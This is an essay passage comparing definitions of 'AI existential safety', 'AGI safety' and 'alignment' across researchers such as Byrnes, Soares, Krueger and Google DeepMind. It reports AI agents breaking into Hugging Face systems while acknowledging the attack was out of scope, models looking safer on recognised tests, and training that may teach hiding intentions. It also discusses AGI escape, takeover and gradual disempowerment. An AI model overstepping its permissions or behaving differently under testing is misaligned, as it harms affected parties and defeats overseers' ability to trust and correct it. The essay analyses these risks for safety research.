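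On a strict reading, these names may not cover case (c), in which an AGI kills most people against its designers' wishes, even though it seems like the obvious example of what they are for. Some people survive, so notkilleveryoneism has not literally failed, and Critch's definition applies only if the survivors eventually die out too. Bostrom's wider definition also applies if the survivors never recover what humanity has lost. People who use any of these names surely want to prevent case (c), so the wider definition is closer to what they care about.

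In case (d), the AGI does exactly what a murderous user intends. Preventing this is existential safety if the plan threatens humanity's survival, because the name refers to the outcome, whoever intended it. Critch and Krueger consider both terrorists who develop such a system and thieves who steal one from a careful laboratory. They would call the murderer's AGI "misaligned", since they apply that word to any prepotent AI that humanity cannot survive, but in Christiano's sense it is aligned with the murderer. Their research agenda leaves out one version of the case, in which AI only helps someone invent a new weapon, but the name "existential safety" covers it.

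Case (e), in which obedient AI systems gradually leave people without influence, is close to what Critch considers the most likely route to extinction. He compares it to pollution from cars, where each driver gets to work on time but harms everyone slightly, and nobody wants the result. In a scenario from Critch and Krueger, fully automated companies outcompete the others, first in fields like finance and manufacturing and perhaps later in mining and forestry. Once these companies can supply each other with everything they need, people have nothing left to bargain with. The companies' waste or resource use could then make the Earth uninhabitable, even though nobody was responsible for the whole.

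Critch and Krueger call an economy run mostly by and for machines a bleak prospect, but not yet a threat to human survival. So case (e) falls outside existential safety as they define it if the obedient AIs keep everyone alive, comfortable and powerless forever. Burden and colleagues' definition covers that outcome if a permanent loss of influence is as bad as extinction, but Critch wanted to avoid arguments of that kind. Anyone who calls gradual disempowerment an existential safety problem needs to say which definition they mean.

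The sealed AGI in case (f) counts as a success as long as it stays sealed. Critch and Krueger list several ways it could get out, including a mistake by the developers, theft, and the system adopting its own release as a goal and achieving it.

Even if nobody ever builds AGI, as in case (g), people would still have to guard against other AI systems. A system that copies itself too fast to stop, or that manipulates governments, might be prepotent without being an AGI. Under Bostrom's definition, it is also an existential catastrophe if a civilisation never reaches technological maturity, so a permanent ban on AGI might replace one existential risk with another. That would not be a failure of *AI* existential safety, which only concerns catastrophes that AI causes. But humanity would have to face its other existential risks without whatever help a safe AGI could have given.

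## "AGI safety"

"AGI safety" narrows "AI safety" to a kind of AI, rather than to a kind of harm as "AI existential safety" does. The term doesn't specify how severe the harm must be or whether it can be intentional, and people who use it have differed on both points.

### Catastrophic accidents

Steve Byrnes has the narrowest definition. He calls an AGI safe if its actual behaviour doesn't lead to what its own designers would consider a catastrophic accident. Its motives don't matter, so an AGI that wants to kill everyone but can't is safe. A safe AGI can also cause small accidents, or harm that its designers wanted. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes limits the technical problem to a single team trying to build a single AGI without causing a catastrophe that nobody wanted.

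Such an accident might look deliberate. Byrnes considers the objection that buggy software usually does nothing purposeful, so an AGI would set out to kill everyone only if somebody had given it that goal. He agrees that many bugs would produce a program that isn't intelligent. But designers with good intentions can also produce a capable AGI with the wrong goal, like the paperclip maker in Bostrom's example.

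By this definition, if an evil person uses an AGI to kill everyone, AGI safety has still succeeded. Byrnes admits that this sounds odd, but argues that people in other fields use "safety" the same way. "Nuclear weapons safety" covers bombs that go off by mistake, for instance after a plane crash, but not the deliberate, authorised launch of a nuclear missile. Byrnes considers deliberate misuse of AGI a real problem, but separate from AGI safety.

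The comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't fully support his argument. A nuclear weapon exists to kill people, so one that kills them on its owner's orders is working properly. Most AGIs would presumably be commercial products, and makers of ordinary products treat some deliberate harm as a safety matter. For example, a drug company may sell a painkiller in small packets to make overdoses harder, including intentional ones. Also, a thief who sets off a stolen bomb causes neither an accident nor an authorised launch, and the comparison gives no reason to treat him like a president who orders one.

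Letting designers judge what counts as an accident has another strange result. If a designer who thinks machines ought to replace humanity builds an AGI that does so, killing everyone, the AGI still counts as safe, because the designer doesn't consider the outcome an accident.

AGI safety in the narrow sense excludes deliberate use of AGI to cause harm, but Byrnes's account of the danger suggests that such use matters a great deal. He points out that the first AGIs will depend on people to generate electricity and manufacture chips. For an AGI that wants power, killing everyone at that stage would be a "murder-suicide", so it is unlikely to happen by accident. It could still happen if a human programmer wanted everyone dead, so deliberate use may be the likelier route to extinction during that period. Byrnes expects the period to last years rather than decades, and thinks that an AGI might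 make its power irreversible before the period ends, so preventing accidents would be urgent from the start.

### Google DeepMind's wider definition

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind plans to prevent "severe harm", by which they mean incidents that would significantly harm humanity. They distinguish four kinds of risk:

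- *Misuse*: a user tells the AI to do something harmful that its developer does not want, such as attacking a country's infrastructure.
- *Misalignment*: the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving convincing answers that it knows are wrong.
- *Mistakes*: the AI causes harm without realising it. An AI that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs repair.
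- *Structural risks*: harm arises from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing one person or one system would not have prevented it.

The paper covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. They leave out structural risks because these often require new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't create.

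This is wider than Byrnes's definition because it includes misuse, but it leaves out harm that the developer intends. Misuse is defined as going against the developer's intent, so if the murderer in case (d) developed the AGI himself, the killing isn't misuse. It isn't misalignment either, because the AGI does what its developer wants. It also isn't a mistake, and it isn't structural, because stopping one man would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas are not exhaustive. The gap makes sense in a company's plan for its own products, but a government would need to fill it.

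The word "accident" is also ambiguous, so two researchers who both say they work on AGI accidents could be working on quite different problems. For Byrnes, the main example of an accident is an AGI that schemes its way to power against its designers' wishes. Google DeepMind (2025), in its announcement of the paper, uses "accidents" instead of "mistakes" for the third area, which the paper leaves out. In the announcement's terms, Byrnes's example is misalignment.

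Shah and colleagues deliberately don't say how bad a harm must be to count as severe. They leave that for society to decide, except at the extremes: the permanent destruction of humanity clearly counts, and a self-driving car crash doesn't, because human drivers already cause fatal crashes regularly.

They do give a good reason to treat severe harm separately. With most technologies, people can release a product in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. That doesn't work if the first failure could be a disaster for humanity. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule this out by calculation before testing a bomb.

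The argument depends on the size of the harm, so it would apply equally to an AI that isn't general. For illustration, Shah and colleagues imagine an AGI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. But they say that their four areas apply to AI in general, and that the risks don't begin at any single level of capability. "Severe AI risk" would describe the paper's subject at least as well as "AGI safety".

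### A 50% chance of killing a billion people

In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, Nate Soares of MIRI calls an AGI "safe" if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He took this threshold from Yudkowsky, who wrote in *AGI Ruin* (published by MIRI) that he would accept a powerful AGI with slightly better odds.

Yudkowsky and Soares set the bar so low because they think nearly all the difficulty is in reaching it. Yudkowsky believes that an AGI built with current techniques would be almost certain to kill everybody, and that anyone who could bring the risk below 50% could probably get it below 5% with only slightly more effort. Soares's definition also requires no proof of safety, unlike the chain of proofs that Yampolskiy hoped for. Soares doubts that people will be able to prove much about the AI systems that matter.

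Soares compares the problem to finding a probabilistic circuit, one that uses randomness and sometimes gives the wrong answer. If a circuit answers a yes-or-no question correctly 51% of the time, taking the majority answer from about 13,500 independent runs gives the correct answer 99% of the time. Most of the work is therefore finding a circuit that does better than chance.

Nobody can deploy an AGI 13,500 times and go with the majority result, since a single bad deployment might kill everyone. The comparison has to rest on the looser idea that whatever knowledge gets the risk down to 50% will get it down much further. Whether that is true depends on where the 50% comes from. Suppose a team has a method that works perfectly if one assumption about how AGIs learn is correct, and the team gives the assumption a 50% chance of being correct. More work on the method won't lower the risk until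 somebody finds out whether the assumption is correct.

The definition also needs a condition about usefulness, because existing AI systems already pass the test. Soares says the hard part is making AI both safe and relevant. He expects that anyone who gets an AGI under the 50% line will probably do so by keeping it too weak to be of much use. He therefore requires the AGI to be capable of a "pivotal act", one that ends the period in which somebody else's AGI could destroy the world. Yudkowsky's version already mentions a "pivotal" engineering task.

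One of Soares's readers asked about AGIs that are basically virtual humans, which might be both capable and safe. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that he would be more or less content to see someone like Paul Christiano receive the keys to the universe, expecting him to hand them back later. A digital Christiano, if anyone knew how to make one, would then presumably pass the test without being weak. The usefulness condition also assumes that the world needs a pivotal act. Someone who would rather rely on a treaty against AGI has no reason to include that assumption in the definition of "safe".

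The threshold would make a terrible public definition. Suppose eight billion people are alive and two companies have built equally useful AGIs. The first has a 49% chance of killing everyone, the second has a 51% chance of killing 1.1 billion people, and both are otherwise harmless. On average, deploying the first would kill about 3.9 billion people (0.49 × 8 billion), and deploying the second would kill about 560 million (0.51 × 1.1 billion). Only the first counts as safe, even though it would kill about seven times as many people on average and is the only one that could cause extinction.

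The threshold also applies to each deployment separately. If five companies each deployed an AGI like the first one, and the risks were independent, humanity would have about a 3.5% chance of surviving all five.

Soares was explaining why the problem is hard, not proposing a rule for regulators. But a legislator who heard that a laboratory had built a "safe AGI" would not guess that the word allowed a 49% chance of extinction. Whether the threshold seems acceptable also depends on a person's forecast. It looks attractive to someone who thinks the alternative is almost certain death, but reckless to someone who thinks an ordinary AGI would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

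### Why Byrnes and Ngo chose "AGI safety"

In *Branding*, a short online post, Byrnes gives three reasons for preferring "AGI safety" to "AI alignment". The first is that engineers, politicians and military leaders already understand and value safety, while people who hear "AI alignment" for the first time don't know what it means.

Someone replied that, according to a friend who had visited Washington, military leaders dislike the word "safety" because they are interested in weapons. Another commenter thought they might be happy to learn to handle a gun safely but suspect that "safety" means banning guns. Byrnes answered that he had been thinking of DARPA, the American military's research agency, which has programmes called "Safe Genes" and "Safe Autonomy", though he wasn't sure DARPA was typical. The British and American governments dropped "safety" from their AI institutes' names in 2025,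 which is better evidence than these anecdotes and suggests that officials like the word less than Byrnes thought.

Byrnes's second reason is that much of the work isn't about alignment. Some researchers study how to confine an AI, limit its effect on the world or build one without goals, and others forecast when AGI will arrive. "AGI safety" can cover all of this work, which leaves "alignment" free for a narrower use. This is probably his best argument, but it doesn't fit his own definition very well. Forecasting and strategy are mostly about what many companies and governments will do, whereas his technical problem concerns one team with one AGI. He seems to use "AGI safety" both for a broad field and for the part of it that his blog series covers.

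Byrnes's third reason is that "value alignment" is easy to misunderstand. If love is a human value, an AGI with human values might seem to need to fall in love, when people want it to help *them* find love. He compares the better idea to a pointer in programming, which shows where to find a value but doesn't contain the value itself. The AGI's goal would likewise refer to what people value, without the AGI having to share their feelings. This is a good objection to "value alignment", but it doesn't apply to Christiano's "intent alignment", which only requires the AI to try to do what people want.

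In 2020, Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, was about to publish a series of essays titled "AI safety from first principles". A reader passed on Critch's complaint that "AI safety" was too broad, and suggested replacing it with "AI existential safety", "AI as an extinction risk" or "AI alignment". Ngo thought the complaint was reasonable but didn't much like the alternatives, so he proposed "AGI safety".

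The reader agreed that this was more specific, but objected that the essays were about extinction, not medium-sized failures of AGI. Ngo asked who was talking about medium-sized risks from AGI. He wanted to convey that AGI would be so important that people should think of existential safety by default. He also thought "extinction" in the title would make the work seem weird, because even people in the field rarely used the word.

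Someone in the discussion replied that they *had* talked about such risks, and quoted a chapter that defined a catastrophe as at least ten million deaths. The chapter's example is an AI that attacks civilisation and destroys a large part of it, but is itself destroyed in the process. Killing ten million people is much worse than a car crash but much less bad than extinction. Still, this doesn't weaken Ngo's argument much, since a reader who takes "AGI safety" to include such an attack has understood him well enough. A bigger weakness is that the argument depends on everybody expecting AGI to be enormously powerful.

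### The trouble with "AGI"

Byrnes doesn't need to say exactly where "AGI" begins, because he writes about algorithms that could do everything people can do, which would be well past any reasonable boundary. A law that applied only to AGI would need a precise boundary, because officials would have to decide which models it covered, and each company would have a reason to say its own model fell just short.

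The vagueness also lets people claim success too easily. Soares worries that researchers will build something safe but useless and then argue that it counts as an AGI. He makes this complaint about the label "AI safety", but it applies even more to "AGI safety", because the claim of success depends on what "AGI" means.

An AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous, which is partly why Critch and Krueger coined the term "prepotent AI". Shah and colleagues point out that different capabilities make different severe harms possible. A system that is unusually good at biology might help someone make a more dangerous virus even if it can't run a business. Taken literally, "AGI safety" doesn't cover preventing this, though anyone worried about global catastrophes would want to prevent it.

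Harding and Kirk-Giannini object more fundamentally. They read Ngo's use of "AGI safety" as a sign that he accepts the Catastrophic Conception of AI safety. In their view, he uses the term as another name for AI safety, not for a separate field or a part of it.

The discussion about Ngo's title suggests that he did not think "AI safety" and "AGI safety" meant the same thing. He changed the title after someone argued that "AI safety" covers more than his subject, and he called the argument reasonable. He may well have seen "AGI safety" as one part of a larger field, which would make his position closer to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's than they realise.

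They would still oppose a separate field for existential risk, whatever its name. The atmosphere calculation is a partial answer to their objection, because harms too severe to let happen even once have to be studied with different methods. But that is a reason to separate severe harms from other harms, which the term "AGI" doesn't do.

Claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived create a newer problem. When Byrnes revised his series that January, he rejected the idea that current AI was AGI. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* suggests testing whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, without any human help. He wrote that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, were "wildly, comically short" of this. If people were like LLMs, he says, they would need angels to keep giving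 them tasks and stop their projects from going off course. The models that led Jensen Huang to announce in September that AGI had arrived came out after Byrnes wrote this, but his test shows how a model could do extremely well on exam questions and still fall short of what he means by AGI.

If Huang is right, "AGI safety" now refers to the safety of products already on sale. People who worry about much more capable systems would need a different name, perhaps one with "superintelligence" in it. Shah and colleagues already make a similar distinction by leaving new risks from superintelligence for future work. If Byrnes is right, AGI safety is still about machines that nobody has built. A listener can't tell which meaning is intended without knowing what the speaker thinks of current AI.

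Calling an LLM an AGI could lead to a dangerous mistake. A company could show that its LLM is safe and announce that it had achieved "AGI safety", even though, on Byrnes's view, it had made almost no progress on the problem he works on. Byrnes sees hardly any overlap between making LLMs safe and making brain-like AGI safe. He thinks that LLMs follow instructions fairly sensibly largely because they learned by imitating human writing, and that this won't carry over to an AGI that learns by trial and error from rewards.

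### The seven cases

For the first five cases, the table shows whether preventing the event belongs to AGI safety. For the last two, it shows whether the outcome counts as success.

| Case | Narrow sense (Byrnes) | Wide sense (Shah and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Self-driving car crashes | No | No |
| (b) Bank's model lends unfairly | No | No |
| (c) AGI kills most people against its designers' wishes | Yes | Yes, as misalignment |
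| (d) AGI carries out a murderer's plan | No | Yes, as misuse, unless he developed the AGI |
| (e) Obedient AIs leave people without influence | No | A structural risk, which the paper leaves out |
| (f) Sealed AGI does nothing | Yes, while the box holds | Yes, while the box holds |
| (g) Nobody builds AGI | No accident, but the problem remains | Partly |

Both definitions exclude the car crash and the unfair loans because the harm is too small, but the name alone would cover both if an AGI were driving the car or assessing the loans. An AGI doing either job seemed far-fetched when Ngo asked who was talking about medium-sized risks from AGI. It is an ordinary possibility to people who think AGI has arrived, and they could reasonably expect "AGI safety" to include both cases.

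Case (e) would not count as an accident under Byrnes's definition, even though nobody wanted the result. The definition considers only one team and one AGI at a time, and each company's designers would say that their own AI did what they intended. Shah and colleagues think some of their technical work would still help. If developers can train models to follow whatever rules they choose, governments can require rules that protect people's influence.

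The sealed AGI of case (f) passes easily. Byrnes imagines running an AGI in a sealed box at the bottom of the ocean, then burning the unopened box and launching the ashes into the sun. He agrees that this would be safe, but nobody would pay for it. Soares would not count it as a success, because such an AGI can't perform a pivotal act.

If nobody ever builds AGI, as in case (g), no AGI can cause an accident. But Byrnes wants it to be *possible* for a careful team to build one without a catastrophe, and in this case nobody has worked out how. In Shah and colleagues' view, criminals could still misuse less capable systems, and people would miss out on benefits such as better medicine and education. They think giving up those benefits would require significant evidence and careful thought.

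## "Alignment", and how it differs from safety

Byrnes calls an AGI safe or unsafe based on what it does, and aligned or misaligned based on what it is trying to do. Other people use "alignment" to mean good values, good results, or all the research on getting good results from advanced AI. *The problem with the word alignment* lists six problems that various people call "the alignment problem", including avoiding an AI takeover, making an AI's reasoning understandable to people, and making sure that AI doesn't erode human agency.

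Rob Bensinger of MIRI has explained how some of this confusion began. MIRI worked with Stuart Russell to introduce "alignment" as a blander term than "Friendly AI", which made the problem sound as if it were only about giving an AI the right values. But Russell, and later Christiano, had their own ideas of what "alignment" should mean, and MIRI failed to reach agreement with them. Bensinger has more or less given up hope of a single definition.

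### Four meanings, from narrow to broad

Christiano's intent alignment is the narrowest definition, requiring only that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. Suppose an AI goes to buy apples because it believes its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. Christiano calls this AI aligned because it was trying to please the user. An aligned AI can also misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or make a moral mistake. Knowing more would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

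Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise. It isn't clear what an AI is "trying" to do, and we can't simply infer it from the AI's training objective. Evolution, for example, selected people for having descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many as possible. He thinks "what the operator wants" is even harder to define.

Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote Google DeepMind's safety plan, liked the definition because it separates motives from competence. He argued that a well-meaning AI will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction, so the most urgent problem is getting its motives right. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, objected that some problems of competence are urgent too. A well-meaning AI might give people power faster than their moral judgement can keep up, or persuade them with wrong moral arguments. Dai thought that calling these problems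 "competence" suggests they can wait. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to decide which research comes first, but he still wanted a word for the problem of motives.

Russell's value alignment concerns what people care about, not only what they ask for. In an essay for Edge, he complained that AI researchers treat a machine's objective as someone else's responsibility. If a machine is very good at pursuing a bad objective, they say that its decisions were great and only the objective was wrong, an excuse he said nobody would accept from a person. He wanted machines to learn what people value by watching them. For example, a household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning would learn that coffee is desirable in some circumstances.

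The robot learns to help its owner get coffee, not to want coffee for itself. Byrnes's objection that an AGI with human values might need to fall in love therefore doesn't apply to Russell's idea.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague, defines value alignment mathematically as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human values, but only the human knows those values at the start. This gives the robot a reason to learn them and the human a reason to teach them.

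In older work, the robot watches a person who acts as if nobody were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the pair can do better. For example, a person alone in a kitchen would make coffee as quickly as possible, but someone teaching a robot might open the cupboard slowly and point at the cups. In the game's best strategies, the human actively teaches and the robot actively learns.

The game has only one human in it. Russell knows that people are inconsistent and that their values differ from place to place. According to Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he replied to a critic that he knows of nobody in alignment research who believes in a single universal set of values to put into machines. That answers the charge of naivety, but it leaves open what the robot should do when two owners disagree about whether to open a window.

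Intent alignment means that an AI intends to do what people want. Bensinger uses "outcome alignment" for a broader category that includes intent alignment, in which the AI actually does what people want. He counts research as alignment if it helps people do ambitious things safely with very capable AI. That includes work on understanding what happens inside a model, and even work on keeping a hostile AI too incompetent in some respects to carry out its plans.

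A critic found it strange to call an AI "aligned" if it desperately wants to murder everyone but can't get away with it. Bensinger answered that many political alliances are like that. Calling two countries aligned doesn't imply that they wish each other well, and an engineer can align the parts of a machine that has no wishes. English has other words for good intentions, such as "benevolent". He has a point about the English, but Christiano's sense is now so common that people have to add the word "outcome" to make Bensinger's meaning understood.

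Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, uses the term most broadly, for the whole research topic of how to develop advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. This even includes debates over how fast an AI might gain abilities once it passes some threshold. He considers Russell's value alignment the main problem within this topic. He compares building an AI to building a rocket, which somebody has to point in a particular direction. The comparison fits intent alignment better than it fits his own definition, because forecasting how quickly rockets will improve is not part of aiming one.

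### How alignment and safety come apart

Byrnes calls an AGI aligned if its motives are the ones its designers intended, and unsafe if it causes a catastrophic accident. In a chapter of his series that he last revised in January 2026, he describes how an aligned AGI could still be unsafe.

The designers might not have thought carefully enough about what they wanted. For example, they might ask for the design of a fusion power plant and forget to ask whether the same design makes it easier to build nuclear weapons. Or the AGI might mean well but make a mistake. Suppose its designers ask it to build a better successor that is also well behaved. The first AGI remains aligned, but it gives the successor the wrong motives, and the successor gets out of control and kills everyone.

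An AGI can also be safe without being aligned, if its designers restrict it so much that it can't do serious harm whatever its goals are. They might limit what it can reach, what it knows about the world, or how large an effect it can have. Byrnes thinks such restrictions are worth using as extra protection, but he expects each one either to fail against a capable AGI or to limit it so much that there would be no point in building it.

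He concludes that alignment is very close to being both necessary and sufficient for safety, though strictly it is neither. He says that if a team can build an AGI that sincerely wants to help, they can start by asking it what to do and how, and will probably muddle through from there.

This conclusion depends on several assumptions. The AGI has to have motives in the ordinary sense, as Byrnes thinks a brain-like one would. Its good motives also have to extend to the right tasks. Byrnes mentions that people might learn to build AGIs that sincerely try to solve engineering problems without learning to build ones that sincerely try to help people think about their own values. Asking an AGI of the first kind what it ought to do would be useless. The designers also have to be careful, since Byrnes leaves out what happens when a careless rival builds a misaligned AGI.

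He also assumes that time is short. He thinks a heavily restricted AGI is no solution because it can't do much before another group builds a dangerous one. But that argument is about usefulness, which isn't part of his definition of safety. If a treaty kept every other group from building AGI, a team could run a restricted AGI for decades, and safety without alignment would be much more practical. People who work on AI control also dispute his pessimism. They think they can get valuable work out of an AI with bad motives, but Byrnes believes their arguments depend on that AI being an LLM.

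Safety engineers see a wider gap between alignment and safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that alignment isn't enough for safety and shouldn't count as part of it. For example, a delivery robot that always brings the parcel does what its designers intended, even if it sometimes runs over someone's foot. The argument is convincing if "intent" means a written specification, because people forget to write things down. It is less convincing for an AI that is trying to do what its designers want, since they presumably also want it to avoid hurting people.

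### What GPT-3 changed

For years, many AI researchers thought it was silly to talk about what an AI wants. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger says that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, changed their minds. It had been trained only to predict the next piece of text, so it didn't follow instructions, but people could get it to do useful things if they were clever about what they typed. If someone typed a short list of fruits with their French names and then wrote "apple", GPT-3 would probably add "pomme". It could already translate, but it didn't act as if it "wanted" to when someone simply asked for a translation.

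Further training fixed this and turned the model into a product that anybody could use. According to Krueger, a problem that most researchers had dismissed as nonsense very quickly became central to AI. But researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to *do* what people want, whereas it had previously meant getting an AI to *want* to do what people want. The two meanings differ whenever a model fails because it lacks the knowledge to succeed.

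The new meaning appears in the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Jha and colleagues point out that the paper describes models that give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users". They call this sense of alignment "task reliability". It covers ignorance too, since a model can give an untruthful answer simply because it doesn't know the true one. Taken to its conclusion, it makes a model misaligned whenever its answer falls short of the best possible one, even if the only fault is a mistake in algebra.

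*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a respectable reason for the change. Scientists still don't know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. In practice, much research therefore deals only with behaviour, which researchers can at least observe, and takes "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" as its working definition of alignment.

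Harmful behavior can come from what an AI wants. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann quotes one agent as saying that the attack was "outside intended scope" and that it should continue because its peers were doing it. The agent apparently understood what its developers intended, so teaching it more about their intentions would not have fixed this.

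The two meanings can even lead to opposite recommendations. Jha and colleagues give the example of training a model until the reasoning it writes out no longer contains anything objectionable. The model then behaves as intended, but the training may have taught it to hide its intentions. They also give the example of reducing a model's tendency to make things up. This is progress in alignment for anyone who wants reliable answers, but someone who fears a takeover may worry that it makes the model more competent without improving its goals.

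Some people now use "alignment" as the modest, practical word and "safety" as the alarming one. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger reports that a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Five years earlier, he says, the same person might have said the reverse. This is only one conversation, but someone whose job is to make a chatbot follow instructions could easily hold that view.

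### What the word hides

Krueger thinks the looser use of "alignment" makes the situation seem better than it is, and he describes several ways in which this happens.

Krueger says that people confuse an aligned AI with an AI they *know* to be aligned. He calls the difficulty of knowing "the assurance problem", and thinks it may be much harder than alignment itself. Developers train an AI by trial and error, much as someone trains a dog with treats, rather than writing its goals into it, so it is hard to tell afterwards what its goals are. When a company announces that its model is aligned, Krueger says, it means that the model appears to the company to be aligned.

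There is good evidence for this gap. Großmann cites a study in which models trained further on descriptions of how safety tests work then refused harmful requests more often on the tests. This suggests that a model that recognises a test can look safer than it is. He also cites proofs that no general procedure can check whether an arbitrary program satisfies an alignment property for every possible input. He acknowledges that these proofs concern the worst case and don't rule out checking a particular, restricted system.

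Krueger also objects to the phrase "solving alignment", because alignment comes in degrees and no AI has ever been perfectly aligned. He would rather ask how aligned is aligned enough, which he says nobody knows. The answer depends partly on scale. If an AI misbehaves in one task out of a million, a person who uses it ten times a day will probably never notice. If people give it a hundred million tasks a day, it will misbehave about a hundred times a day, and whether that is tolerable depends on what it does when it misbehaves.

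Aligning an AI with its user's intentions also differs from aligning it with their values. Researchers who call today's models "pretty aligned" usually mean that the models follow instructions. A translation app only has to translate when asked, but an agent that acts on its own initiative has to guess what its user would want next. If people give such an agent real power, a small difference between its values and theirs might be enough for it to do something they hate and refuse to give the power back. Krueger expects these agents to become popular anyway, because they will be more useful.

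The senses are easy to confuse, and even Krueger mixes them. He defines intent alignment as "the AI behaves as intended", the behavioural meaning he criticises elsewhere in the same essay. In Christiano's sense, an AI could behave as intended for years and still be misaligned, if it was only waiting for a chance to do something else.

His next worry is superintelligence. Methods that work on current models may fail on much smarter ones, partly because a smarter AI may be able to trick its testers by behaving well. AI companies also plan to have AI build smarter AI, which then builds something smarter still. The result could be so different from today's systems that people would need entirely new methods to align and check it. Byrnes's well-meaning AGI with the murderous successor is an example of how one step in this chain might fail.

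Finally, calling an AI "aligned" doesn't specify whom it is aligned with. Krueger expects competition to influence this more than anything people care about will. An AI might be perfectly aligned with a group planning a coup, or it might learn the selfishness and short-sightedness of the organisation that trained it.

*"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* makes a similar complaint and introduces the words "aimability", the ability to give an AI whatever goal one chooses, and "goalcraft", the choice of a good goal. In the writer's informal Twitter polls, respondents split fairly evenly over whether "alignment" covers only aimability or both. Polls of one person's followers don't show much about researchers in general, but such a split among people interested enough to answer suggests that "alignment" is too ambiguous for a technical term.

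These criticisms mostly apply to people who show that an AI is aligned in a narrow sense and then claim credit for alignment in a broad sense. Yudkowsky's definition avoids several of them, because an AI that serves a coup or turns on its owners does not produce good outcomes. But a definition that demands good outcomes can be too broad. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000, to the delight of its users. If transformers later led to a disaster, anyone who judged alignment by its eventual results would have to say that the AI had been misaligned all along. He recommends setting the target in advance, as courts do when they judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time.

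### Gradual disempowerment

Krueger's main reason for thinking alignment is not enough is gradual disempowerment, the process behind case (e). In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society through small improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover. According to the summary reprinted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the AIs would not need to seek power together for this to happen.

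People influence large institutions partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without them. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, even if officials don't care about them. A company needs employees who are willing to turn up. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions lose this reason to treat people well, even if people keep all their rights.

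Losses in one area can then cause losses in another. Whoever owns the automated economy can pay for films and news, and can lobby the government. Changes in culture and politics also affect the economy, for instance if voters come to accept that machines should make more decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think this could go on until people can't reverse it, which they would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives.

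Every AI in this story can be aligned with the company that runs it. As Krueger says, the companies don't fundamentally care about people, only about profit, so AIs aligned with them would pursue profit.

The process may begin before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If the humans in those teams let the AI make their judgements, the teams' work may no longer reflect human values. The teams could still win because they are faster, and a growing share of the economy would then depend on judgements that no person had fully made.

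*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites a similar, earlier idea from Christiano. In 2019 he thought a sudden takeover was unlikely and expected a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes society better at getting what it can measure, at the expense of what it can't. So although his definition of alignment is the narrowest, he never assumed that alignment was the only problem.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and describes one in which people hand over decisions to AI without ever challenging it. Critics can object that people who lose jobs and influence tend to notice, and that they strike, vote for restrictions and sometimes break machines. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that strikes work because employers need the strikers, and that votes count for less once elected politicians depend on companies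 that don't need voters. This answer is plausible near the end of the process, but much less so at the start, when people still have most of their influence and might use it.

Whether gradual disempowerment shows that alignment isn't enough also depends on the definition of alignment. It does show this for intent alignment, since each AI in the scenario does what its operator wants. If the AIs were aligned with the values of people in general, they might warn everyone or refuse to help. If alignment means getting good outcomes from AI, gradual disempowerment is an unsolved alignment problem. Krueger's argument is aimed at people who say "solve alignment" but mean only the technical problem, and it works against them.

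Technical work may still be useful here. Jha and colleagues suggest that making models less inclined to flatter users could help people keep their own judgement. But a model better at contradicting its users also gives its developer more influence over what they believe, which is another way for people to lose control. Someone has to decide which danger is worse, and calling both projects "alignment" doesn't help them decide.

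### The case for "alignment"

Soares says he cares about "alignment" and dislikes being called an AI safety researcher. Safety is only part of what he wants. He thinks humanity should eventually build superintelligence and use it to make the long-term future as good as possible, without killing everybody along the way. He worries about AI that is safe but useless, and he complains that people who talk about "safety" often think nobody should ever take a risk.

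Yudkowsky has a related objection. He writes that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because a bridge that falls down is just a badly built bridge. Likewise, getting an AI to produce good outcomes should be part of building one, and "AI safety" makes it sound like an extra. This is excellent advice for AI developers but a weaker reason to drop the word "safety". Bridges also have inspectors and weight limits, and much of the work of preventing an AI catastrophe similarly involves checking and restricting systems rather than designing them.

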